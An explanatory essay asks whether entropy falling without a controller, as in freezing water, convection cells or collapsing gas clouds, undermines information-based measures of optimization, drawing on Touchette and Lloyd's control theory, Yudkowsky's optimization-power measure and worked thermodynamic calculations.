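# Entropy reduction without a controller, and whether it refutes information-based measures of optimization

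## The claims that a crystal is supposed to refute

When a tray of water freezes on a cold night, its molecules pass from a vast number of possible arrangements to a much smaller number. A molecule in the liquid may be almost anywhere in the tray, while a molecule in the ice stays close to one site in a lattice. The water's entropy, which is roughly the number of arrangements open to it on a logarithmic scale, falls, and the entropy of the surrounding air rises by more. Nothing sensed where the molecules were, and nothing chose among different ways of moving them. (The tray stands outdoors because a freezer has a thermostat, and somebody could then argue about the thermostat.)

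Controller-free entropy reduction is a fall in a system's entropy that happens under its own dynamics and surroundings, with no sensing or selection of actions. Candidates include freezing water, convection cells in a heated pan, and gas clouds collapsing into stars. Physics can account for all of these, but they raise a problem in the theory of agency, where several writers have tied optimization to falling entropy. Optimization here means pushing the world toward particular outcomes from many starting points, as a builder does in putting up a house or a thermostat does in warming a room. If a fall in entropy is enough to make something an optimizer, ice would seem to be one. Ice would also seem to show that something had information about the water, if a fall in entropy is evidence of such information, and it is hard to say what had it. How far the crystal undermines the link between entropy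 and optimization depends on the exact claim.

### A box with two switches

Entropy, in the sense of the information theorist Claude Shannon, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which state a system is in, given a probability distribution over its states. For a system X with states x the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A closed box contains two switches, each up or down. If all four possible states are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify the state. If one state has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, because guessing the likely state is nearly always right. Alex Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022) gives the larger example of a Rubik's Cube, where identifying one scrambled state takes about 65 bits. The entropy of a tray of water is the same sort of quantity,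 calculated over molecular arrangements and usually expressed in other units. Entropy reduction is the entropy of the initial state minus that of the final state, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), so it is positive when entropy falls.

A controller is a part of the world whose state selects which dynamics act on the system. The idea comes from control theory, where Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) gave each controller state c its own rule, p(x′|x,c), for where the system goes from each of its states. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) combined the sensor, which reads the system, and the actuator, which acts on it, into the single variable c. Their running example has one switch. With two switches, the controller can be a panel on the outside of the box with four settings: leave both switches alone, flip the first, flip the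 second, or flip both.

Control is blind, or open-loop, when the action is statistically independent of the system's initial state. Touchette and Lloyd compare it to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. A panel stuck on "flip both" is blind. It sends the four states to four different states, so someone who did not know the positions before still does not know them, and the entropy stays at 2 bits. Setting the panel by a coin toss is also blind, and it can increase the entropy. If both switches are certainly down, the entropy is zero, but it rises to 1 bit if a coin decides whether to flip the first one.

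Control is sighted, or closed-loop, when the action depends on the system's initial state. Suppose a wire runs from the first switch to the panel, and the panel flips that switch only if it is up. The first switch then always ends down and the second is as uncertain as before, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. With a wire from each switch, both end down and the entropy is zero.

What the wires supply is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the initial state X and the controller's state C it is

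I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows C. With one wire, anybody who reads the panel learns where the first switch started, which cuts 2 bits of uncertainty to 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit. With two wires it is 2 bits. Under blind control it is always zero.

| What acts on the switches | Mutual information (bits) | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) |
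|---|---|---|---|
| Panel always flips both | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Panel flips the first switch if it is up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel flips each switch that is up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Panel flips the second switch if the first is up | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lever presses both switches down | 0 | 0 | 2 |

So far the bits of information and the bits of entropy reduction have matched, but they don't have to. A panel that flips the second switch whenever the first is up has 1 bit of mutual information but doesn't reduce entropy, because its action still maps the four possible states to four distinct states.

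The lever is the more awkward case. It presses both switches down whatever their positions, so it takes the entropy from 2 bits to zero without any information. Touchette and Lloyd remark that information is necessary when the available actions only shuffle the states, but would not be if the controller could use dissipative actions, which send many states to few. If we replace the lever and the panel with a spring behind each switch, both switches drop when the box is left alone. The entropy falls by the same 2 bits, but there is nothing left to call a controller, just as with the tray of water.

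### Why anyone ties optimization to entropy

Linking optimization to a fall in entropy is appealing because an optimizer makes the outcome predictable from many starting points. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, gives the examples of a house and a chess game. The bricks and timber may start scattered in many ways, but they end up in one of the few arrangements that match the architect's plans. A strong player likewise steers many different middle-game positions to checkmate. In both cases an observer who is very unsure about the beginning can be fairly sure about the end, and this drop in uncertainty is a fall in entropy. Dovetail, a research group that studies when optimizing behaviour implies an internal model, similarly writes in *Optimization* that "optimization steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space."

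Counting optimization in bits goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, divides by the total number of outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. Hitting a one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits of optimization. If someone most wants both switches down and gets that outcome, they have hit one state in four, which is 2 bits, equal to the entropy reduction in the box.

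Yudkowsky saw the resemblance and described his quantity as a negentropy (a shortfall of entropy) relative to a preference ordering. The preference ordering lets the optimizer care about some variables and ignore others. When a person forces a switch of unknown position to "on", one bit of entropy leaves the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The person doesn't care about the photon, so entropy has gone down relative to what they care about, even though the physical total has not.

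Engineers also make this link, but more cautiously. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit a system's entropy a prerequisite of control, though they grant that control requires more. A thermostat that kept a room at an average of 20 degrees by letting it swing between 0 and 40 would be a bad thermostat because it allowed too much entropy. But a room stuck at 3 degrees has very low entropy and is still too cold.

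The researchers at Dovetail have a further reason to care. They work on the conjecture, stated in *Agent structure problem*, that a system which behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of an agent inside. That structure is usually thought to include a model of the world. Turning the conjecture into a theorem requires a mathematical stand-in for the behaviour and another for the model, and entropy reduction and mutual information, respectively, are about the simplest candidates. If a controller's actions are independent of the present state of the world, it cannot be using a model of that state. Mutual information is therefore a minimum requirement, though a very low one, since even the wire from the switch to the panel meets it, and few people would call that a world model. *Goal directed optimisation requires information about the…* (2026), the product of a Dovetail research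 fellowship, accordingly treats mutual information as "a simple proxy for world modelling."

Dovetail's main concern is AI safety. The group regards agents as an especially dangerous kind of system, and a theorem of this sort would let someone bound how agentic an AI system is from its behaviour alone. If freezing water shows the relevant behaviour but contains no model, then the behaviour alone does not establish that a system contains one.

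### Three claims, and which of them anyone needs

The crystal could be meant to refute any of three claims. The strongest is the bare entropy claim, that every entropy reduction is optimization and the number of bits lost is the amount of optimization. On this view, the wired panel and the springs each count as 2 bits of optimization. It is hard to find anyone who holds this claim without reservation. Altair comes closest in a footnote in the introduction, which gives a decrease in entropy as the "quickest gloss" on optimization but immediately adds that the phrase hides "innumerable subtleties."

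Anyone who accepts the bare entropy claim has to class ice as an optimizer, but they can do so without contradiction. The objection is that this classification is absurd, so it will persuade only people who find it absurd.

The information claim is less ambitious, since it leaves open what optimization is. It holds that every entropy reduction shows that something had information about the system. A single real counterexample would refute it, and the box with springs certainly looks like the right kind of case. But a defender has a possible reply. As Daniel C points out, reversible laws of physics never send two different microstates (complete specifications of every particle) to the same one. Whatever distinguished the water's original arrangements from each other must therefore survive somewhere, in the air if not in the ice. Whether a trace left afterwards counts as *holding information*,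 in any sense that mattered to the freezing, depends as much on what the claim means as on the physics of ice.

The excess claim is the most cautious. It needs one more definition: the blind maximum is the largest entropy reduction that any blind action can achieve, over all possible initial distributions. The excess claim is that entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum requires at least that many bits of information about the system, or

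I(X;C) ≥ ΔH − ΔH(blind maximum).

If the panel can only flip switches, the blind maximum is zero, so a 2-bit drop in entropy implies that the panel had at least 2 bits of information. If the panel can also use the lever, the blind maximum is 2 bits, and the same drop implies nothing about the panel's information. Touchette and Lloyd proved this claim as a theorem within their model, so any dispute has to be about whether a controller and a set of blind actions are well defined for a tray of water.

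The crystal may therefore refute one of these claims and not another, and the dispute is partly over which claim anyone needs. Somebody who wants a general science of optimization, with agents as a special case, may want something close to the bare entropy claim. Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* has roughly this aim. It calls optimization "the weaker thing" and includes balls rolling into basins. Somebody who wants to infer an internal model from behaviour would find the information claim very convenient if it were true, since it requires only watching the system. The excess claim supports the same kind of inference but also requires knowing what blind actions could have done.

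Arguably, none of the three is quite the right tool. The 2026 fellowship post argues that reducing entropy is a less intuitive aim than moving the world toward some goal distribution, which can itself have high entropy. In poker, for example, the best strategy with a fairly strong hand before the flop may be to raise, call and fold with substantial probability each, because a player who always does the same thing is easy to exploit. A measure that rewarded only predictability would give the better player a lower score.

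There are four possible responses to the crystal. One is to reject bare entropy measures and count a fall in entropy as optimization only relative to something else, such as Yudkowsky's preference ordering. Another is to accept crystals as weak optimizers, much as Dovetail's *Defining optimization* and Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) count systems with an attractor. An attractor is a set of states toward which a system evolves from a wider set of starting states. People drawn to the excess claim would instead subtract a baseline, which is what would have happened without optimization, and count only the remainder. The strictest response is to count an entropy reduction only if the process used information about the system to produce it, which would include the wired panel but not the springs.

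## What freezing, convection and gravitational collapse do to entropy

People on every side of this dispute tend to assume the physics without checking it. Water loses entropy when it freezes, and so does a gas cloud that radiates heat as it contracts. But some crystals gain entropy as they form, and most convection cells have more entropy than the still fluid they replace.

### Freezing water, in bits

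Chemists usually state entropy in joules per kelvin for one mole of a substance (6.02 × 10²³ molecules, or 18 grams of water). One bit of entropy equals k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K). One bit per molecule is therefore R ln 2, or about 5.76 J/(mol K), where R is the gas constant, so dividing a molar entropy by 5.76 gives bits per molecule.

Melting a mole of ice at 0 °C takes about 6,010 joules. Dividing that heat by the temperature, 273 K, gives an entropy of fusion of 22.0 J/(mol K), and freezing lowers the water's entropy by the same amount. The reduction is 3.8 bits per molecule, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits for the whole mole (18 grams), enough to fill nearly 300 billion one-terabyte drives.

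Freezing water leaves about one arrangement in fourteen for each molecule, which lowers the entropy by log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits per molecule. The molecules lose mostly the freedom to move and turn relative to close neighbours. The drop would be about 79 bits if a molecule could be anywhere in the liquid and were then known to be at one particular site out of 6 × 10²³. But nobody looking at the ice knows which molecule went to which site, and since the molecules are identical, physicists don't count a swap as a new arrangement in either phase.

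Ice also has many possible arrangements. Standard tables imply that liquid water at 0 °C has about 11 bits of entropy per molecule and ice has about 7, largely because its molecules still vibrate. Gold loses less entropy than water when it freezes, about 1.6 bits per atom.

Water often has to cool somewhat below 0 °C before it freezes, so suppose that the tray freezes at −10 °C. The change in the water's entropy depends only on where it starts and ends, which allows an easier route for the calculation: warm the liquid to 0 °C, freeze it there, and cool the ice back to −10 °C. The heat capacities are about 75.3 J/(mol K) for the liquid and 37.7 for the ice, so

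ΔS(water) = 75.3 ln(273/263) − 22.0 − 37.7 ln(273/263) ≈ 2.8 − 22.0 − 1.4 = −20.6 J/(mol K).

A change in entropy is negative here when entropy falls, as is usual in physics, whereas an entropy *reduction* is positive when entropy falls. The same three steps release about 5,630 joules per mole. Air at 263 K that absorbs this heat gains 21.4 J/(mol K) of entropy, so the total entropy rises by 0.8 J/(mol K).

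| Temperature at which water turns to ice | Water, J/(mol K) | Surroundings, J/(mol K) | Total, J/(mol K) | Total, bits per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | −20.6 | +21.4 | +0.8 | +0.14 |
| 0 °C | −22.0 | +22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 °C | −23.4 | +22.6 | −0.8 | −0.14 |

The change of sign is easier to understand if we ignore the heat capacities. Freezing then lowers the water's entropy by 22.0 J/(mol K) at any temperature, while the 6,010 joules per mole it releases raise the air's entropy by 22.8 J/(mol K) at −10 °C but only 21.2 at +10 °C. Freezing at +10 °C would therefore lower the total by 0.14 bits per molecule, or about 8 × 10²² bits for 18 grams. The odds against that are roughly two to the power of 8 × 10²² to one, so water doesn't freeze at that temperature.

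The tray is therefore a real case of controller-free entropy reduction.

### Crystals that gain entropy

Not all crystals form this way, even though crystals look orderly and people often describe entropy as disorder. The standard exception is a box of identical hard spheres, which exert no force on each other except that they cannot overlap. Wang, Dhumal and colleagues (2025), in *Frenkel's entropy-exchange mechanism in monodisperse, nearly hard-sphere colloids*, trace the work on it back to a prediction by Kirkwood and Monroe in 1941 and to Alder and Wainwright's computer simulations of 1957–1960. The spheres begin to freeze when they fill 49.4% of the volume, and at 54.5% the whole box is crystal. In 1986 Pusey and van Megen observed the same behaviour in colloids, suspensions of tiny particles in a liquid.

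Because the spheres don't attract each other, crystallizing releases no energy, and only entropy can drive the transition. This means the orderly crystal can have more entropy than the fluid, which was controversial at first. According to *Pathways to self-organization* (2016), a review of crystallization, the fluid has more entropy when the spheres fill less than 49% of the volume, and the crystal has more when they fill over 55%. In between, the two coexist.

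Crowding restricts the spheres more in a fluid than in a crystal. *Soft Condensed Matter (Materia Condensata Soffice)* splits the entropy into two parts. The first depends only on the average density at each point and is greatest when the density is uniform, as in a fluid. The second depends on how much the spheres get in each other's way. In a crowded fluid, a sphere can hardly move unless its neighbours move too, whereas a sphere on a lattice has room to move around its own site. Above a certain density, the entropy gained from this extra room exceeds the entropy lost because the density is no longer uniform, so the crystal has the higher entropy. Wang and colleagues credit the physicist Daan Frenkel with describing this as an exchange of long-range configurational entropy for short-range vibrational entropy.

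Counting arrangements leads to the same point. In the Simons Foundation's *Sharon Glotzer* (2017), a profile of a chemical engineer who studies such crystals, Glotzer says that when particles are crowded enough "there are more patterns that are crystalline than patterns that are disordered". An isolated box of hard spheres therefore becomes less predictable in its details when it crystallizes, even though it looks tidier, and under the bare entropy claim this would count as negative optimization.

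Even the result that hard spheres gain entropy when they freeze depends on holding the volume fixed. If a piston keeps the pressure constant instead, the spheres pack into a smaller volume as they freeze and lose entropy. At coexistence the two phases have the same free energy per sphere, and hard spheres have no potential energy, so the difference in entropy is the pressure times the difference in volume, divided by the temperature T. The volume per sphere falls from 1.060 to 0.961 cubic diameters, and the usual value for the pressure is about 11.6 kT per cubic diameter. Each sphere therefore loses about 1.15k of entropy, or 1.7 bits, which is close to the figure for gold. The heat released raises the entropy of the surroundings by the same amount.

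We also can't work out how fast a change will happen by comparing entropies. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about a million spheres would need 300 million years to separate spontaneously into fluid and crystal, because small crystals tend to dissolve before they grow. They simulated two million spheres and got both phases to appear by making the spheres slightly soft and scattering small crystal seeds through the fluid.

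Helium-3, the lighter stable isotope of helium, is an exception among real substances because below some temperature its liquid must have less entropy than its solid. Its nucleus has a spin that can point one of two ways. In the solid, the spins hardly affect each other unless the temperature is extremely low, so each points up or down at random and contributes one bit of entropy per atom. In the liquid, the spins are correlated, and *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) explains that this makes the liquid's entropy fall towards zero in proportion to the temperature.

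The physicist Isaac Pomeranchuk worked this out in 1950. The two entropy curves cross at about 0.32 K, according to Lee (2023), in *The Discovery of Superfluid Helium-3*. The reversal ends before absolute zero because the spins in the solid line up in a regular pattern, which they begin to do below 10 millikelvin, according to lecture notes from Binghamton University. At 0.1 K, where the liquid still has some entropy, helium-3 gains roughly half a bit of entropy per atom when it freezes.

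At such temperatures, helium-3 absorbs heat as it freezes, unlike water, so squeezing the liquid into a solid cools the mixture. Lee, Osheroff and Richardson used this method in the 1972 experiments in which they discovered superfluid helium-3, and Lee says it can reach about 1 millikelvin. The melting pressure also rises as the temperature falls. *The AB transition in Superfluid 3He* (2021) derives this from the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which sets the slope of the melting curve equal to the difference in entropy divided by the difference in volume. The solid has the smaller volume but the larger entropy, so the slope is negative.

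This reversal also occurs in helium-4, which has no nuclear spin. *Melting curve of 4He* reports that at very low temperatures the liquid has about a fifth of the entropy that vibrations give to the solid.

These cases are a problem for anyone who uses entropy to capture the idea that crystals are orderly. Solid helium-3 has a regular lattice, as ice does, but at 0.1 K it has more entropy than the liquid. If the amount of optimization is the entropy lost, then melting is the optimizing process at that temperature.

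### Convection cells and the entropy they export

*Order from disorder led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (1977), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of Ilya Prigogine's prize, distinguishes crystals, which can exist in isolation, from dissipative structures, which last only while energy or matter flows through the system. The best-known example of a dissipative structure is the pattern of convection cells, called Bénard cells, that appears in a layer of liquid heated from below and disappears when the heating stops.

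The cells start because warm fluid at the bottom is lighter than the cool fluid above it. If a small parcel of warm fluid drifts upwards, buoyancy pushes it further. Viscosity slows it down, and heat leaking into its surroundings removes its buoyancy. The Rayleigh number compares these effects:

Ra = gαΔT d³ / (νκ),

where g is the strength of gravity, α the fluid's thermal expansion, ΔT the temperature difference, d the depth, ν the viscosity (per unit of density) and κ the rate at which heat diffuses. Between rigid plates the critical value is about 1,708. Below it any small disturbance dies away and heat crosses the fluid by conduction alone. Above it some disturbances grow until the fluid turns over in regular rolls or cells. For argon at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, a difference of one degree is enough once the layer is about 2.5 centimetres deep.

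Prigogine's account of such order separates two contributions to a system's entropy. Processes inside the system can only produce entropy, but exchange with the surroundings can carry it away. Suppose that 100 watts enter a layer of fluid at 310 K and leave at 300 K. Each second 0.323 J/K of entropy comes in with the heat and 0.333 J/K goes out, so the fluid exports a net 0.011 J/K, or about 10²¹ bits. In a steady state the fluid produces entropy at the same rate as it exports it, so its own entropy stays constant.

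The large amount of entropy that convection cells export doesn't show that the cells have low entropy, because a motionless layer that conducted 100 watts between the same two temperatures would export exactly as much. Convection increases the heat flow. Attard (2012) calculated in *Optimising Principle for Non-Equilibrium Phase Transitions and Pattern Formation* that at a Rayleigh number of 5,000, the rolls carry about 2.1 times the heat that conduction would. Exporting entropy explains how a fluid can stay out of equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the fluid lost entropy when the pattern formed.

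In *Principle of Maximum Entropy Applied to Rayleigh-Bénard Convection*, Kita remarks that nobody appeared to have calculated how entropy changes when convection begins, and suggests that one reason is disagreement about what to hold fixed. He calculated the change for a dilute gas, holding the number of particles, volume, energy and heat flow fixed, and found that entropy rises as the gas goes from conduction to convection.

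The reason is that a gas has most entropy when its temperature is uniform. For small variations at nearly constant pressure, Kita's formula puts the shortfall at

(5/4) k × the average of (δT/T)²

per atom, where δT is the local departure from the average temperature T. In a conducting layer of gas at 273 K, with one degree between bottom and top, this comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ k, or about two millionths of a bit per atom. Convection mixes the gas and evens out its temperature. At ten times the critical Rayleigh number it removes more than nine-tenths of the shortfall. These figures are for an idealized gas that slides freely along the plates, but Kita (2007), in *Entropy Change through Rayleigh-Bénard Convective Transition with Rigid Boundaries*, got qualitatively the same result for gas that sticks to them.

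Attard, who treats the plates as heat reservoirs and follows straight rolls of different widths, gets more mixed results. The fluid usually has more entropy when it convects than when it conducts, but it has less in many stable patterns with very wide rolls, and sometimes temporarily has less while the rolls are forming. He also disputes Kita's broader idea that a driven system settles into whichever steady state has the most entropy, because the rolls that form don't maximize the fluid's entropy. In every case he examined, the total entropy of the fluid and reservoirs rose throughout, and nearly all of the rise was in the reservoirs.

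Convection cells and the conducting layer they replace both have lower entropy than a gas with the same energy at one uniform temperature, but the conducting layer's entropy is usually the lower of the two. Replacing conduction with convection therefore usually doesn't lower entropy. This makes convection a much weaker example of controller-free entropy reduction than freezing water, although it may still be a good example of controller-free pattern.

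### Contracting clouds and isolated clusters

Gravity turns thin, nearly uniform gas into stars, and there are two opposing effects on the gas's entropy. As a cloud shrinks, its particles have fewer positions open to them. They also speed up, which gives them a wider range of velocities. For a uniform cloud of N particles with no internal motions, Wallace (2009), in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, writes the entropy as

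S = Nk (3 ln R + 1.5 ln K + constant),

where R is the radius and K the total kinetic energy. In bits per particle, this is 3 log₂ R + 1.5 log₂ K plus a constant.

The virial theorem, a general result in mechanics, connects the two terms. When a cloud's own gravity balances the motion of its particles, its potential energy U is −2K, so its total energy E = K + U is −K. Potential energy is proportional to −1/R, so K must be proportional to 1/R. If the cloud halves its radius and settles back into balance, its kinetic energy doubles:

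change in entropy = 3 log₂(½) + 1.5 log₂(2) = −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 bits per particle.

The positions narrow by more than the velocities widen, and the gas loses 1.5 bits per particle each time its radius halves.

The cloud can do this only by losing energy. If its kinetic energy starts at K, gravity releases 2K as the radius halves. Half of this makes the particles move faster, and the other half has to leave, usually as radiation. The cloud therefore gets hotter as it loses heat, which physicists describe as having a negative heat capacity. The heat loss can also be used to check the result. The cloud gives off 1.5NkT of heat as its temperature rises from T to 2T. Dividing the heat lost at each step by the temperature at that step, and adding up the results, gives 1.5Nk ln 2, which is again 1.5 bits per particle.

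The radiation carries away more entropy than the gas loses because it leaves from the surface, which is cooler than the interior, and a given amount of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. A young star's surface is at a few thousand kelvin, while its interior may be at millions. The contraction continues until something stops it, such as fusion replacing the energy the star radiates.

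Wallace estimates how much the entropy of ordinary matter as a whole has fallen by comparing the hot gas of the early universe with the inside of present-day stars. He gets a fall of about 25k, or 36 bits, per proton or neutron. He stresses that the estimate is very crude, and his density for the early gas looks too high. A lower density would make the fall larger.

A contracting cloud can gain entropy if its heat cannot escape. In Wallace's model, an isolated uniform cloud that starts at absolute zero gains entropy until it has contracted to half its original radius. Further contraction would lower its entropy, so the contraction stops there. *Entropy of gravitationally collapsing matter in FRW universe models* likewise finds that, to a first approximation, a collapsing gas gains thermodynamic entropy when the energy that gravity releases heats it.

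Star clusters show both effects at once. A globular cluster is a ball of about a million old stars. Here, each star can be treated as a particle and the energy of its random motion as heat. The cluster has little gas and the stars are electrically neutral, so this energy can't readily escape as radiation, but it can flow from the cluster's dense core to its outer envelope. The core then contracts, heats up and loses entropy, while the envelope expands, cools and gains entropy. If a small amount of heat Q passes from a core at temperature T₁ to an envelope at a lower temperature T₂, the core loses Q/T₁ of entropy and the envelope gains a larger amount, Q/T₂. The flow also increases the temperature difference, which drives more flow. Astronomers call this the gravothermal catastrophe. In real clusters it continues until close encounters form tightly bound pairs of stars, which release energy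 and keep the cluster stable for a while.

Accounts differ on whether gravitational collapse lowers the entropy of the collapsing matter. Goldstein (2001) says in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* that gravitating matter tends to clump because clumped states have larger entropy. Wallace replies that collapse does raise total entropy, but usually not the entropy of the matter that collapses. His calculation supports this for ordinary clouds and stars. He treats black holes as an exception, because when a neutron star collapses into one, the entropy of the collapsed object itself rises by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Forming a black hole therefore differs from freezing, which lowers the entropy of the matter that crystallizes.

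### What the figures depend on

The change in entropy depends on what counts as the system. When water freezes at −10 °C, it loses 3.6 bits per molecule, but the water and air together gain 0.14. Similarly, the core of a star cluster loses entropy while the cluster as a whole gains it. Some boundaries are more natural than others, because ice has a surface, while the line between a cluster's core and its envelope is largely the astronomer's choice. The second law doesn't determine which boundary to use. It applies to whatever is isolated, and someone studying optimization may care about something much smaller.

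The choice of variables can reverse the sign of the entropy change even if the boundary stays the same. Someone who recorded only the positions of helium-3 atoms would presumably find that freezing made them more predictable, and would miss the spins that make the solid's entropy higher than the liquid's. For hard spheres, the part of the entropy that depends only on average density favours the fluid at every density, and only the part due to the spheres' interference with each other favours the crystal.

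The calculated entropy also depends on which variables have had time to settle. Wallace gives the example of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature. A chemist can calculate the mixture's entropy as though it were in equilibrium, because collisions quickly share out the molecules' energy. But the mixture would have more entropy as water vapour, and more still if its nuclei could fuse into iron. The chemist leaves out both possibilities because forming water would take an extremely long time without a spark, and fusing into iron would take effectively forever.

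A further choice is coarse-graining, which means grouping many microstates together and asking only which group the system is in. A coarse description of convection might record just the width of the rolls. In one of Attard's simulations, rolls of a known width became unstable and gave way to new ones. He ran it nine times from the same starting width, with random noise added, and got four different final widths, which occurred four, three, one and one times. If these frequencies are treated as probabilities, the entropy of the width rose from zero to about 1.75 bits. Nine runs are too few for a reliable figure, but they show that a regular pattern can emerge while uncertainty about *which* pattern increases.

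The opposite extreme is a description that groups no microstates together. Under reversible laws, the entropy of an isolated system's exact probability distribution never changes, because different microstates never evolve into the same one. If the tray and the cold air around it form an isolated system, their exact joint entropy therefore stays constant. The thermodynamic total rises by 0.14 bits per molecule because it adds the entropies of the water and the air as if they were independent, leaving out the correlations that freezing creates among their molecules.

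Even the water's own 3.6 bits depend on the observer starting with some ignorance. In classical physics, an observer who knew the exact position and velocity of every particle at the start, and could calculate what followed, would assign the water zero entropy both before and after it froze, even though the same ice would form.

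## The view that entropy reduction alone is not optimization

The first of the four responses is to stop treating bits of lost entropy as bits of optimization. Asking whether ice is an optimizer at all doesn't settle much, because some people are content to say yes. Asking *how much* it optimizes is harder on the bare entropy claim:

1. If the amount of optimization is the number of bits of entropy lost, then a process that loses more bits optimizes more.
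2. Eighteen grams of water lose about 2 × 10²⁴ bits when they freeze. Builders who turn a heap of 10,000 bricks into a house remove about a million bits from the positions of the bricks.
3. By this measure, then, the water optimizes about two billion billion times as much as the builders.
4. In fact it optimizes far less than they do, if it optimizes at all.
5. So the amount of optimization is not the number of bits of entropy lost.

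The figure for the builders allows 100 bits per brick, which is more than enough to specify a brick's position on the site to the nearest millimetre and its orientation to the nearest degree.

Measuring the water and the bricks at the same level of detail doesn't save the claim, though a defender could object that the comparison uses molecules for one and millimetres for the other. If we count molecules throughout, the water in the mortar loses far more than a million bits of entropy as it binds into solid crystals, which is more than the bricklayers remove by arranging the bricks. At the scale of millimetres, a tray of water looks much the same as a tray of ice, so the bricklayers correctly rank higher. But that ranking depends on somebody's decision that the positions of bricks matter and those of molecules don't.

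Some agents remove more entropy than the tray does, such as the operator of a skating rink, who freezes about 50 tonnes of water. But when a square kilometre of lake freezes to a depth of ten centimetres with nobody controlling it, the water loses nearly two thousand times as much entropy as the water in the rink.

Premise 4 rests on intuition, though a widely shared one. People who count crystals as optimizers call them weak ones, so they need the premise too.

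The argument refutes the second half of the bare entropy claim, which equates the amount of optimization with the bits of entropy lost. The first half, that every entropy reduction is optimization of *some* amount, still holds if someone can supply another scale for that amount. The argument doesn't affect the information claim, because that claim concerns whether anything held information about the water and doesn't rank anything. The excess claim also holds, because it limits how much sensing can add to what blind actions achieve, and the tray stays within that limit once freezing counts as something that can happen without sensing.

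Touchette and Lloyd never claimed that reducing entropy is enough for control. They grant that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", and a definition they gave in 2004 suggests what else it might require. They call a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, the controller has at least one action that takes the system there with certainty. In the box of switches, the panel passes this test because its four settings lead to the four different outcomes from any starting position. The lever fails because it can only put both switches down, even though it removes 2 bits of entropy and the panel, used blind, removes none. The tray also fails, because on a cold night its water can reach only one final state and the tray has no setting that would change this.

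### Goals that raise entropy

The measure also fails for goals that require entropy to rise. A croupier who shuffles a new pack starts with one known order and aims to make all possible orders equally likely, which raises the entropy from zero to about 226 bits. Measured by entropy reduction alone, a perfect shuffle would score about minus 226 bits. Touchette and Lloyd mention that an engineer might want to raise entropy for mixing or for anti-control, which means destabilizing a system on purpose.

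Games can also reward unpredictability. Poker does, but matching pennies is easier to calculate. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a mismatch shows heads with probability p, and the opponent has worked out p. The opponent's best reply is to show whichever side is likelier, which wins an average of |2p − 1| pennies a round.

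| Player's chance of showing heads | Entropy of the player's move (bits) | Average loss per round (pennies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The best strategy has the most entropy, even if we measure the winnings instead of the moves, as a defender might suggest. The player who always shows heads loses every round, so the result is perfectly predictable, while the player who randomizes wins or loses with equal chances, so the result has 1 bit of entropy.

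High entropy is no better as a sign of skill, of course. Milk left in tea mixes thoroughly by itself.

### Ranking the outcomes

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure adds a preference ordering, which these examples lack. The score in *Measuring Optimization Power* is −log₂ of the fraction of states ranked at least as high as the outcome, with every state counted equally unless someone supplies other weights. For a person who wants as many switches down as possible, getting both down scores 2 bits. Getting one down scores about 0.4 bits, because three states in four are at least that good, and getting neither down scores zero. For someone who wants both switches up, the springs score zero, even though they remove the same 2 bits of entropy.

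Scoring single outcomes is awkward in matching pennies, because neither side of the coin is better. For cases like this, Yudkowsky suggests ranking plans by their expected utility. Here a plan is a probability p of playing heads. If all values of p count equally, only one plan in fifty is within 0.01 of an even chance, so a player who gets that close scores about 5.6 bits.

Nothing so far excludes the crystal. If we rank the water's arrangements by how crystalline they are, ice ranks near the top and scores 3.8 bits per molecule, the same as before. Allowing any ranking even admits cases that the entropy claim alone would exclude. When gas spreads through a room, its entropy rises, but the gas gets an enormous score if we rank the exact arrangement it reaches above all others. Similarly, thirty coin tosses score 30 bits if we rank the resulting string first.

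The ranking therefore has to come from somewhere other than the outcome. Yudkowsky had described the same measure slightly earlier, in *Optimization* (2008). A commenter there named Robin objected that any behaviour might count as optimizing some preferences. Yudkowsky replied that one must be able to use the supposed preferences to make predictions in advance. He also says that a statement of what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the total description of what happens. In the coin example, naming the preferred string takes 30 bits and shortens the description of the tosses by 30, so there is no gain. If the next 30 tosses produced the same string, the statement would save another 30 bits without getting any longer.

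The crystal scores very well on this test. The short sentence "Water prefers to be crystalline" saves about 10²⁴ bits in describing one tray, and it applies again to the next tray on any night cold enough.

Two other commenters on *Optimization*, Shane and Phil Goetz, made the ice-tray argument with an algorithm in place of the ice. Goetz's example is the task of finding the point closest to zero. Enlarging the space of candidates raises the score without limit but makes the task no harder, so a trivial program can outscore anybody. Yudkowsky replied that optimization power, intelligence and difficulty are different things. He added that whether he calls something an optimization process depends on whether it reaches the same goal on many occasions and from many starting points, but freezing water does that too. He also suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the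 resources used, which would hardly lower the tray's score, since it does no computing and gives out energy as it freezes.

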